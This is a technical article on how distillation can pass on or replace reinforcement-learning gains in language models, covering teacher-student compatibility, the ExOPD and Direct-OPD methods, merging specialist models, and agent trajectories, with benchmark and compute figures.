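*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models with up to about 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers. They often learned more from short solutions or a teacher closer to their own size, and a mixture of long and short examples worked better than long ones alone. Very small sets of examples also seem to suit large students best. *LIMR* (2025) reports that RL on 1,389 selected problems matched RL on the full set of 8,523. It also reports that, for smaller models with little data, this kind of RL can be more effective than fine-tuning.

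Experiments published in April 2026 suggest that the simplest explanation, a capacity gap, is only part of the problem. A capacity gap means that a small network can't represent what a large one does. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) varied the teacher in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the attempts and the teacher scores each token.

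The first comparison used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and two teachers with similar scores. One teacher was Alibaba's finished Qwen3-4B, used without its long-reasoning mode, and the other was Qwen3-4B-Base after RL. The RL-trained base was consistently the better teacher. From the start of training, it also shared more of its 16 most probable next tokens with the student. Qwen3-4B's overlap with the student caught up later in training, but the student it taught never reached the same accuracy.

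The second comparison used DeepSeek's distilled models. The student was the 1.5B model, and three teachers had learned from the same R1 traces:

| Teacher for DeepSeek's 1.5B student | The teacher's own RL | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B student | none | no improvement |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, made from that 7B student | yes | large gain |
| JustRL-1.5B, made from the 1.5B student itself | yes | over 80% of the gap to the teacher closed |

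The 7B model without RL scores slightly higher in mathematics than JustRL-1.5B, yet the student learned nothing from it. Li, Zuo and colleagues argue that the 7B model had nothing new to teach, because it had learned from the same data as the student and its higher score came from fitting that data better. The student's size can't be the reason, since JustRL-1.5B also has 1.5 billion parameters and scores almost as high as the 7B model.

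In the reverse experiment, JustRL-1.5B was the student, and its teacher was the model it had been before RL. The student fell back almost exactly to its pre-RL level. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was DeepSeek's 7B model, even though that model scored higher than JustRL-1.5B. Apparently, the two teachers gave high probability to nearly the same tokens on the student's own attempts.

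These results are encouraging for the idea of paying for RL once, because distillation transferred what RL had added to the teacher, and a fresh copy of the student picked up most of it. But developers who update models in stages risk losing RL gains they have already paid for, since distilling from an older or larger teacher can wipe them out. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and the tests were all in mathematics, so the pattern may not hold for larger models or other subjects. The benefits of a teacher's size may also transfer sometimes, since DeepSeek's students clearly gained a great deal from the ordinary traces of a much larger teacher.

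It is unclear why the 7B teacher failed, since its scores contained useful information. When one correct and one incorrect attempt were picked at random, it gave the correct one a higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher, JustRL-1.5B. The team suspects that the 7B teacher's corrections at different tokens pulled the student's parameters in different directions and largely cancelled out, but has not tested this.

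### When on-policy distillation is needed

A mismatch between student and teacher can be repaired, usually by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's traces. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried this on the weaker pairing from their first comparison, which had the finished Qwen3-4B as teacher. They fine-tuned the student on 200,000 of the teacher's traces, then switched to on-policy distillation. This student started with much more overlap with the teacher and reached a higher final accuracy than one trained on-policy from the beginning. The student also learned more from the same problems when the prompts used the format from the teacher's RL training.

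When the student lacks a skill or a whole way of working, a developer needs to train it on the teacher's traces first, because on-policy distillation can hardly teach a token that the student almost never writes. On-policy distillation becomes useful once the student can produce the right steps but still chooses badly in situations created by its own earlier steps.

Correcting a single token rarely rescues a student's failed attempt. In October 2026, Li, Hou and colleagues reported on 40 failed attempts at ten problems that the teacher always solved. Replacing one of the student's tokens with the teacher's raised the success rate from 9.9% to 11.3%. Letting the teacher write 128 tokens added about 17 percentage points, and letting it finish the attempt added about 80. The teacher's advantage is spread over many small choices, which suits a method that scores every token.

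Training transferred only part of that advantage. After on-policy distillation, the student agreed with the teacher at about 35% of the positions where they had previously differed. New disagreements, equal to about 13% of the original number, appeared at positions where they had agreed. Corrections from the teacher still improved the trained student's answers. But in a small sample of 16 attempts at problems that the student could solve and the teacher could not, corrections lowered accuracy from 31% to 19%.

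Long attempts are harder still. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5B student with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, varying the maximum length of an attempt. Limits of about 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while training with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in the run. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices became erratic first at the end of its attempts and then progressively earlier. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, the first 1,024 tokens supplied nearly all the benefit. The best length evidently varies, but in both studies the later tokens added little or did harm.

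One cause may be that the teacher can do little better than the student by then. Li, Zuo and colleagues took student attempts of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and let the teacher continue. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's success rate was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the lead was only 2 points. Attempts that run so long have often gone wrong early, so the experiment probably exaggerates the decline for typical attempts. Still, a teacher that can't correct an attempt has little to teach from that point on. The researchers doubt that on-policy distillation in its current form will extend easily to much longer reasoning or to agents that work through many steps.

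## When does reinforcement learning have to be run again?

Distillation copies abilities that some model already has. A developer may still have to run RL again if no available teacher is good enough, if a stronger base model has replaced the old one, or if the model needs skills in a domain that its teachers don't cover.

### Why imitation stops near the teacher's level

Once a student gives every token the same probability as its teacher, it can learn nothing more from that teacher. It then solves the same problems and makes the same mistakes as the teacher, at the same rates.

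Filtering the traces raises this limit a little. Suppose the teacher solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and the developer keeps only the correct traces. A student that copied those traces perfectly would solve that problem every time. But if the teacher never solves a problem, the student has no correct trace to copy.

RL rewards any correct answer, whether or not a teacher could have found it, so developers often run it on students that have already learned from traces. For example, RL on DeepSeek's 1.5B student produced JustRL-1.5B, raising the score from 28.5 to 51.3 on AIME 2024 and from 24.0 to 37.5 on AIME 2025, according to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own experiments, 1,500 steps of RL on the same student took about 160 hours on 32 A100s, or 5,120 GPU hours. DeepSeek's original fine-tuning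 of the student took an estimated 50 to 80 GPU hours on faster H800s. Even allowing for the difference in speed, the RL took at least twenty times as much compute.

The gain was large, but JustRL-1.5B is still far below R1, which scored 79.8 on AIME 2024. RL on a distilled student usually recovers some of the ability that distillation failed to pass on, and more distillation may do this with less compute. In Alibaba's comparison, on-policy distillation improved an 8B student more than RL did, in a tenth of the GPU hours. RL becomes hard to replace when the student has caught up with the best available teacher, or when the better teachers don't suit it.

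### Going past the teacher without more RL

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tried to get a student past its teacher by exaggerating what the teacher had learned from RL. They began by showing that on-policy distillation is already a kind of RL. Let π* be the teacher, π_θ the student and π_ref a reference model, in this case the model from which both teacher and student started. Minimising the reverse KL divergence is the same as maximising

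E[log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where x is a problem and y is an attempt written by the student. The first term is a reward, which is high for attempts that became more probable during the teacher's RL. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Ordinary on-policy distillation gives the two terms equal weight. The new method, called ExOPD, multiplies the reward by a factor λ greater than 1, and the ideal student becomes

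π_θ(y|x) ∝ π*(y|x) · (π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^(λ−1).

With λ = 1, this is the teacher. With a larger λ, the student moves further in the direction that RL moved the teacher. Suppose only "Wait" and "So" are possible next, and RL raised the probability of "Wait" from 20% to 60%. For this one choice, the formula gives an ideal student that writes "Wait" 60% of the time with λ = 1, 70% with λ = 1.25 and 79% with λ = 1.5.

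Yang and colleagues used RL to train separate mathematics and coding teachers from Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode turned off. They then distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of that model.

| Model | Average of four mathematics competitions | Average of three coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher after RL | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
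| Student, ExOPD with λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

The ExOPD students beat their teachers, though only by one or two points. Over a similar period, another 100 steps of RL raised the mathematics teacher to 46.9, while ExOPD reached 48.0 in 50 steps. However, setting λ to 1.5 made training less stable and lowered some scores. The researchers suspect that the student then favored tokens whose very large probability ratios had nothing to do with good reasoning.

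ExOPD gained two points in mathematics, compared with about thirty from the RL that produced the teacher. It therefore looks more like a low-compute extension of an RL run than a replacement for one. The reward depends entirely on how RL changed the teacher, so the student cannot learn from it that an answer is correct when the teacher assigns that answer a low probability.

The student didn't come close to passing a larger teacher. Yang and colleagues also distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which averaged 59.7 on the four mathematics competitions, into the same 4B model. The student reached 42.6 with ordinary on-policy distillation and 45.3 with ExOPD. Direct RL on the same problems had brought the 4B model to 46.0, so distilling from a teacher that scored almost 14 points higher was no improvement. Liu and colleagues likewise found that distilling from teachers outside the student's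 own line often does worse than RL.

Developers can also add a reward for correct answers to the teacher's scores. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives the combined advantage of a token as

A_t = log(π_teacher / π_θ) + α · A_outcome,

where A_outcome comes from comparing attempts by their results, as in GRPO, and α sets its weight. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), this addition in the later MiMo-V2.5 frees the student from the ceiling of any single teacher. But A_outcome is an RL signal, and with GRPO the student again has to make several attempts at each problem.

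### Using a small model's RL to train a larger one

Training a new base model to imitate an old teacher can do harm if the new model is already better than the teacher. Feng and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7B student, which scored 56.7 on AIME 2024, to imitate JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3. The 7B model's score fell to about 50. It picked up the smaller model's weaknesses along with whatever the smaller model had learned from RL.

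Their method, Direct-OPD, separates the two by looking only at what RL changed:

1. A developer runs RL on a small model and keeps a copy from before and after.
2. The larger student writes an attempt at a problem.
3. At each position, both copies of the small model compute probabilities for the tokens that the student considers most likely. The reward for a token is the logarithm of its probability after RL minus the logarithm of its probability before RL.
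4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and those with a negative reward less probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the student's starting point.

Suppose RL raised the small model's probability for "Wait" from 10% to 30% at some position, and the larger student already gives it 50%. Ordinary on-policy distillation would give "Wait" an advantage of log(0.30/0.50), or −0.51, and lower the student's probability towards 30%. Direct-OPD would give it a reward of log(0.30/0.10), or +1.10, and raise the probability further.

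The justification comes from a standard result about RL with a penalty for leaving the starting model. If r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible model after RL satisfies

log(π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

Z(x) depends on the problem but not on the attempt, so the ratio of the two copies' probabilities ranks attempts at a problem in the same order as the original reward did. Anyone with both copies can rank attempts this way without checking any answers. The equation is exact only for a model that has reached this optimum. A real RL run stops earlier, so the ratio only approximates the reward's ranking.

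Feng and colleagues applied the change from DeepSeek's 1.5B student to JustRL-1.5B to three other models, two of which were already better than JustRL-1.5B:

| Student | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

The researchers also tried a second pair of small models, trained on different data, and it improved both students they tested. They then applied the changes from both pairs to Qwen3-1.7B, one after the other, and report that the student could combine them. This suggests that developers could combine the results of several RL runs in one model even if nobody planned the runs together.

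### Half the cost on the first student

Feng and colleagues also compared Direct-OPD with RL on the 7B model itself, using 1,500 RL steps for both routes.

| Route to a better 7B model | Time on A100 processors | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| RL on the 7B model | 320 hours on 32 | 10,240 |
| RL on the 1.5B model | 160 hours on 32 | 5,120 |
| – then Direct-OPD into the 7B model | 4 hours on 8 | 32 |

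The route through the small model took about half as long and led to higher accuracy on AIME 2025. The 7B model improved less when the small model's checkpoint came from step 300 of RL than when it came from later steps. In a separate test with Qwen3 models, 100 steps of RL on a 1.7B model, followed by Direct-OPD, brought a 4B model to 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same score as direct RL on the 4B model.

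In the break-even formula, F is 5,120 GPU hours, c is 32 and R is 10,240. The threshold is 5,120/10,208, or about 0.5, so the method saves compute from the first student. The threshold was ten students in the estimate based on R1, mainly because R1 was much larger than its students, whereas here the teacher is the smaller model. Each additional student takes only 32 GPU hours, so training two would take about 5,200 GPU hours instead of 20,480.

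If this worked for the largest models, a developer could do the expensive search on a small model and pass the result up to each new generation. So far, the evidence comes from three students with at most 7 billion parameters, tested only on mathematics, and all three had already learned long reasoning from larger teachers. Direct RL on the 7B model might also have done better with a different recipe, since *DAPO* and *VAPO* showed that other recipes could improve on DeepSeek's 32B run.

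The reward is also unreliable when the student writes text that both copies of the small model rate as improbable, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large without being meaningful. This happens more often late in an attempt. Feng and colleagues got the best results by training on only the first 2,000 tokens. In one test, accuracy was 48.8% with 2,000 tokens and 45.6% with 6,000. They also had to adjust the penalty during training, because the best strength differed between pairs of models.

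A more basic limit is that a small model can only find strategies that it can carry out with some success. If a large model's next improvement depends on a proof technique that a 1.5B model never gets right, RL on the small model will not reward that technique. This problem should get worse as the students get better, but the published tests are too small to show when.

A new student may also require changes to the teacher. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* that a 4B teacher was less accurate when it continued a student's unfinished attempt than when it started afresh. They gave the teacher 128 steps of RL on such continuations, using attempts by a 1.7B student. During distillation, the teacher both scored the student's attempts and took over parts of them. The student's average on eight mathematics tests rose from 22.5 to 47.7, compared with 30.8 when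 the student had its own RL. Most of that gain didn't depend on the special preparation, since the student reached 45.4 when a teacher with ordinary RL took over in the same way.

Ma and colleagues then trained a 0.6B student with the same prepared teacher, although the preparation had not used that student's attempts. The student's score rose from 9.3 to 30.8, about one point higher than with the ordinary teacher. The preparation therefore helped the second student less than the first, but the developer did not have to repeat it.

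### What developers reuse between generations

An RL run produces millions of attempts as well as a finished model. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) tests whether the saved attempts can be used to train a different model. One student was trained by ordinary fine-tuning on all the attempts in their original order. Another was trained repeatedly on only the last batch, including the wrong answers. On the mathematics tests MATH-500 and Minerva, both scored close to a student distilled from the finished model, whether they had one attempt at each problem or many.

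The wrong answers did little damage, probably because the last batch came from a model only one update short of the finished teacher. Copying all of that batch is nearly the same as copying the teacher. The single batch did worse than distillation on two harder tests when the student had many attempts per problem, while the full archive did better than distillation on one of them. A developer who keeps the attempts from reinforcement learning may therefore not need to generate new traces from the teacher for the next model.

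Technical reports from 2026 describe a good deal of similar reuse. To make Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA fine-tuned a new base model on millions of examples written by other developers' models (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). About 3.7 million mathematics examples came from two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, and 3.5 million programming examples came from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. NVIDIA also used R1, by then well over a year old, to help create data for programming graphics processors and designing chips. Xiaomi used its own earlier specialist models to write the responses for MiMo-V2-Flash's first fine-tuning.

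Both companies then ran RL anyway. DeepSeek did too when it made DeepSeek-V4, although it could draw on R1 and its successors. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company pre-trained two new base models, on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, and trained new specialists with RL by adapting its procedure for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek could reuse the method and keep similar settings, but it still had to generate new attempts.

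These reports don't prove that RL was necessary, because none of them compares the finished model with one trained only on traces. The developers wanted models better than those that had written the traces, and imitation is a poor way to achieve that. Training on the old traces probably let them skip the early part of RL, in which a base model learns to work at length and check itself.

### One specialist per domain

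Running RL in several domains at once causes problems. Xiaomi describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. NVIDIA found that as it added more kinds of task, each domain had fewer examples in a training batch and so a weaker signal. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that most leading developers now address this by copying one model several times, training each copy by RL in a single domain, and using on-policy distillation to merge these specialist teachers into one student. The teachers are usually the same size as the student.

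DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten such teachers. DeepSeek fine-tuned each one on examples from its domain and then trained it with GRPO. It also trained separate versions for different amounts of reasoning, with different penalties for length. The merging step minimises a weighted sum of the student's divergences from the specialists:

L(θ) = Σ w_i · KL(π_θ ‖ π_i), summed over the specialists i.

The student learns from the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and from the coding specialist on programming problems. This merging step replaced the mixed RL stage DeepSeek had used for its previous model. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because scoring only the token the student wrote gave a noisier signal and often made training unstable.

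Xiaomi's report shows how much survived the merge in MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. Some of its results are:

| Test | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
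| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of the report's twelve results. It gained almost all of the improvement available from the RL specialists, but only about a third of the web-research teacher's lead. That teacher had learned from examples instead of RL, which may have made its behaviour harder for the student to adopt. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student before the merge, so the merging stage caused the four-point drop.

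Merging took little compute in Liu and colleagues' small experiments, and the published settings for large models suggest that the same is true for them. NVIDIA had Nemotron 3 Ultra make 16 attempts at each problem during RL but only one during merging, because extra attempts brought no benefit. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a merge of seven specialists that used one attempt per problem and did not check the answers.

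NVIDIA merged its specialists twice. After the first merge, it trained more specialists from the merged model, then distilled both the new and the original specialists into that model. The second round of RL could therefore build on everything the first had achieved. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar process for a later model, with two stages of merging on 128 server nodes. For that model, NVIDIA reserved 10% of a training mixture for a copy of the student, to stop the student drifting in areas that no specialist covered.

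A specialist doesn't always need a full RL run. NVIDIA trained its web-search specialist by fine-tuning on example searches. For office work, it fine-tuned on complete attempts by a strong existing model, then used those attempts as starting points for a shorter form of RL. If another model is already good at a task, the developer can get much of the specialist's skill by training on that model's traces. A developer may not need a separate teacher for behaviour it can describe in words. Hugging Face reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, puts a hint into its model's prompt and then trains the same model to behave that way without the hint.

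### Why an outside expert may not do

Using a stronger model from elsewhere as the teacher may not be an adequate substitute for running RL on a specialist. In *MOPD* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 51.5 on AIME 2025 and 65.3 on AIME 2026 with a mathematics teacher trained by RL from the student's own model line. With the much larger Qwen3-235B as the mathematics teacher, the scores fell to 45.6 and 51.6. When a version of the method that compared several likely tokens at each position was used with the larger teacher, the student scored below 1 on both exams.

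This is the same compatibility problem that Li, Zuo and colleagues found in small models, but in a larger one. It matters for cost because specialists seem to work best when they come from the same model as the student. If that is generally true, a new base model needs new specialists in every domain, even where the previous generation's were excellent. Fine-tuning the new model on the old specialists' traces should reduce the incompatibility. Direct-OPD might too, since it transferred gains between DeepSeek's students and Qwen3 models that reason in different ways. But no developer has reported merging one generation's specialists directly into the next generation's model.

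Merging also works badly when a domain depends on unfamiliar facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports artificial tests in which four student models learned a new procedure from a teacher and got over 95% of their attempts exactly right. When the teacher's advantage was facts that the students lacked, they never got much above 30%. The training signal showed that the teacher preferred a different answer, but it gave the students no way to work out the right answer to other questions. Distilling from a law or medicine specialist would probably run into the same problem if the student lacked the specialist's knowledge, so the student would have to train on the material first.

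### Restoring skills that later training damaged

Training a model on new material can damage skills it gained from earlier RL. Thinking Machines Lab measured this with its company assistant, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on internal documents, by testing what the model knew about the documents and how well it followed instructions.

| Model | Knowledge of the documents | Following instructions |
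|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat examples, which Qwen3-8B had written, limited the damage, but no mixture preserved the original 85%. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation on general chat prompts. This restored four of the six lost points without RL. Knowledge of the new documents also rose by five points, perhaps because the model had become better at answering questions.

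The test supports the idea that a developer who keeps an old copy of a model can restore its lost skills without running reinforcement learning again. The damage was fairly mild, though. The lab doesn't report a recovery result for the model that had fallen to 45%, which would have been a harder test.

The developer of the Chinese model GLM-5 uses the same method to repair damage done by successive stages of RL. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the stages had different goals, and each could weaken what earlier ones had taught. In a final stage, the finished copies of the model from earlier stages became teachers, and the student worked on problems from each teacher's own RL training set. Li, Zuo and colleagues showed that an older teacher can also erase newer gains. Having each teacher score attempts only in the area it was trained for reduces that risk.

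### Which costs come back

Sorting the costs by how often a developer pays them gives a more precise answer than asking whether RL is "paid once":

| Cost | When the developer pays it |
|---|---|
| Working out the RL method and preparing checkable problems | Largely once, since later models can reuse both |
| Writing traces with an existing teacher | Once per teacher, or not at all if the RL attempts are still on file |
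| RL for a specialist | Once per domain, and in current practice again for each new base model |
| Merging specialists, or restoring a lost skill | For every model, but at a small fraction of the RL cost |
| RL to get beyond the best existing teacher | At every advance |

Specialists account for most of this list when a developer covers many domains. Suppose a company trains ten specialists for each of four generations, and 100 models benefit in total. It pays for 40 specialist runs, so each model's share is 0.4 of a run plus its own cost c. If the company could transfer the first generation's RL to the other three, as Direct-OPD does on a small scale, it would pay for only ten runs, and the RL portion of each model's share would fall to 0.1 of a run. But this only preserves the first generation's level of ability, so the company has to pay for more RL to get models better than those specialists.

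Improving a model further doesn't require repeating all of the earlier RL search. NVIDIA's second round of specialists started from a model that had already absorbed the first round, and Xiaomi describes the same cycle, in which a merged student goes back into RL to produce stronger teachers. The new RL only has to produce the additional improvement, but this may take more compute than the last improvement did because the easy gains have already been made. Yang and colleagues' mathematics teacher gained about thirty points from its original RL and less than one from another 100 steps, though a single small model is weak evidence for how RL behaves in frontier models.

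How far the average cost falls therefore depends on how quickly the cost of each advance rises. If RL costs three times as much with each generation, the RL cost per model falls only if each generation is also distilled into more than three times as many models as the last.

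## Does the saving hold for agents that work through long tasks?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, where a model writes one long answer without interruption. An agent works in turns. To fix a bug, for example, it searches the code, reads the results, changes a few lines, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until it submits its changes, known as a patch. The record of these actions and results is called a trajectory, and a student can train on it much as it would on a reasoning trace.

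Part of a trajectory is not the teacher's work, though. The file contents and error messages come from the environment, meaning the computer system that the agent acts on. A student that learned to predict them would be learning to make up its own test results. Training therefore leaves those tokens out of the loss. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TurnOPD*, write the loss for on-policy distillation as

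L(θ) = Σ m_i · KL(π_θ(· | s_i) ‖ π_teacher(· | s_i)) / Σ m_i,

averaged over the student's attempts. Here s_i is all the text before token i, and m_i is 1 if the student wrote the token and 0 if the environment did. If 30,000 of the 40,000 tokens in a trajectory are replies, the student has to process all 40,000 but has targets at only 10,000.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in agent tasks. A student that miscounts in a mathematics problem can write "Wait" and count again, but an agent that deletes the wrong file gets different replies from its environment from then on, and probably no stored trajectory contains them. In the imitation-learning bounds, each wrong action then adds more to the total error, which can grow faster with task length.

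Every new attempt takes time in the environment. *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a project on command-line agents, lets an attempt run for up to 500 turns or four hours. In the simplest form of RL, each training step waits for its slowest attempt, so 100 steps could take 400 hours, or more than two weeks, however many GPUs the developer has. A teacher can generate thousands of trajectories at the same time, because none depends on another, and later students can reuse them without running the environment. Trace distillation should therefore save more time for agents than it does in mathematics. On-policy distillation doesn't have this advantage, since each student has to act in the environment itself.

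### Coding agents trained on a teacher's trajectories

The usual recipe, from *SWE-smith* (2025), is to insert bugs into working software, have a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair them, and train the student only on the successful attempts. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, put the cost at about $0.52 per trajectory. Early results were modest. The agent in *SWE-Dev* (2025), trained on 16,639 trajectories, resolved 22.8% of its test problems.

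Shen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, found a way to do without the tests:

1. The teacher receives a vague instruction to fix some type of problem related to a randomly chosen function, and makes a change.
2. It turns that attempt into a written request for the change.
3. Starting afresh with only the request, it tries to make the same change again.
4. A program calculates what share of the first patch's lines also appear in the second.

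If the first patch has 20 lines and the second contains 12 of them, the score is 0.6. At the scales the team tested, stricter checking made almost no difference to the student. This agrees with the results in mathematics, where traces with wrong answers were still useful.

The resulting 32-billion-parameter student solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token context, and 54.2% with 64,000. This benchmark consists of real problems that users reported in Python software, and a patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. The trajectories and the training together cost about $2,000, or 40 GPU days.

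Shen and colleagues estimate that their method costs 26 times less than RL for the same performance, and 57 times less than *SWE-smith*. They derived both ratios from curves fitted to training runs of different sizes. The 26-fold figure is a comparison with one RL project, SkyRL, so a better RL recipe could shrink it, as happened with DeepSeek's comparison in mathematics. The figure also excludes the cost of training the teacher.

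In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested several agents that different groups had built from the same model, Qwen3-32B. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks in areas such as security and system administration. The average covers seven benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent training | 29.1 | 7.5 | 22.8 |
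| RL, first model | 39.4 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| RL, second model | 42.2 | 4.9 | 26.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 264,000 examples (Nemotron-Terminal) | 41.9 | 25.1 | 40.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples (*OpenThoughts-Agent*) | 54.0 | 26.2 | 44.8 |

The fine-tuned models did much better overall, but this isn't a controlled comparison of methods. Each RL model had a training set of only 4,500 examples, and the groups chose different tasks. The table does show that copying a teacher can produce a fairly general agent, since five of the seven benchmarks weren't used to design the *OpenThoughts-Agent* dataset.

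To find a good dataset, Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments, usually with GLM-4.7 as the teacher. In each, they fine-tuned an 8B model on 10,000 trajectories, which took 160 GPU hours, so the total was at least 16,000 GPU hours, not counting the teacher's computation. The source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, scores on a sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32%. A stronger model was not always a better teacher, as an earlier OpenThoughts project had found for reasoning. Because the team published its data and results, this computation belongs in F, and later developers don't have to repeat it.

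The compute needed per student, c, is fairly low. *Terminal-Universe* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B for two epochs on 31,977 trajectories totaling about 1.42 billion tokens. That takes about 320 H800 hours by the rule of thumb used for R1's students. Attention adds more compute here than it did for R1's traces because the average trajectory has 44,000 tokens.

However, published RL runs for agents can also use relatively little computation. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), RL on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 took between 168 and 401 GPU hours per run, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. Fine-tuning a 9B model on the *Terminal-Universe* data would take an estimated 110 H800 hours. The RL runs used newer and faster processors, so the difference in computation is larger than the difference in hours, but it doesn't appear to be a factor of hundreds. The two kinds of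 training also may not produce equally good agents. The RL runs used only 1% to 2% of the hours that Alibaba used for RL on its 8B model, and probably stopped well short of what RL could achieve.

### Are failed attempts worth copying?

Keeping only the teacher's successes biases the training data towards easy tasks. To correct this, *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses extra information to construct good trajectories for problems that the teacher would otherwise have failed. In one comparison, adding these trajectories raised the student's score by 8 percentage points. Using the same computation for four times as many ordinary attempts by the teacher did not match that gain.

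A simpler option is to keep failed trajectories in the training data. In *Terminal-World* (2026), students trained on 5,700 trajectories did worse when the researchers removed the failed ones, and their scores fell more than when the researchers reduced the amount of data. Training the student to avoid the failed attempts lowered its scores further. The failed attempts probably help because they cover harder tasks and include more examples of noticing an error and recovering from it. A student needs these examples because it will make mistakes that its teacher wouldn't.

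This must have a limit, since a poor agent's failed attempts may contain little worth copying. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, found such a limit in an artificial world. Models trained on four good patterns of planning did well, but success on longer tasks fell almost to zero when the researchers added eight patterns with poor decisions. One bad step early in a plan often made the rest useless. The two results are compatible if most steps in a strong teacher's failed attempts are still sensible.

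### Short tasks did not teach long ones

Men and colleagues built their artificial world to find out where the ability to plan comes from, which is hard with models trained on internet text. They started with an untrained network and taught it to craft items from ingredients, using recipes it had to learn. The shortest solution took 1 to 5 steps for short tasks, 6 to 8 for medium ones and 9 to 20 for long ones. The test used new combinations of familiar items. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts.

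| Training data | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short tasks | 93.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| All short tasks and 5% of the middle ones | 93.8 | 51.9 | 1.3 |
| All short and middle tasks and 5% of the long ones | 91.3 | 47.3 | 11.5 |
| All short and middle tasks and 50% of the long ones | 98.5 | 90.0 | 78.5 |

A model that knew the individual steps could not combine them into longer plans until it had seen some examples of such plans. A few examples helped a great deal, although 5% of the long tasks was far from enough. Some of the variation must be noise. For example, average success on middle tasks fell from 88% to 42% when the researchers added the first 5% of the long tasks.

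If real agents learn in the same way, a developer can't teach a student to handle week-long projects using only trajectories from hour-long ones. The developer needs at least some long trajectories, and therefore a teacher that can already complete the long tasks. A large pre-trained model may generalize to longer tasks better than this small network, because its training data describes many long projects.

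The content of the trajectories also matters. Men and colleagues compared models that wrote out how each action would change the situation with models that only chose actions. Writing out these changes raised average success by 9 points on short tasks and 46 points on long ones. Trajectories that record a teacher's actions but not its reasoning may therefore be much less useful for training a student on long tasks.

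### RL and distillation on the same student

The clearest evidence that a small amount of training can pass on what an agent learned through RL comes from Zhou and colleagues. They trained teachers with RL on three kinds of simulated task, then trained smaller models from each teacher with 100 steps of on-policy distillation. The tasks were household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), shopping in an imitation online shop (WebShop), and searches that require combining facts from several sources. All scores are percentages.

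| Task and student | Before | After distillation | RL-trained teacher | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7B | 0.0 | 83.0 | 90.8 | 4.4 |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 8.2 | 91.8 | 90.8 | 2.9 |
| WebShop, 1.7B | 25.8 | 81.7 | 84.5 | 1.6 |
| Search, 2B | 36.1 | 47.8 | 59.0 | 4.5 |

On the first two tasks, the students nearly matched or slightly outperformed their teachers within a few hours. On search, the student closed only half of the gap to its teacher. Those hours don't include the RL that produced the teachers.

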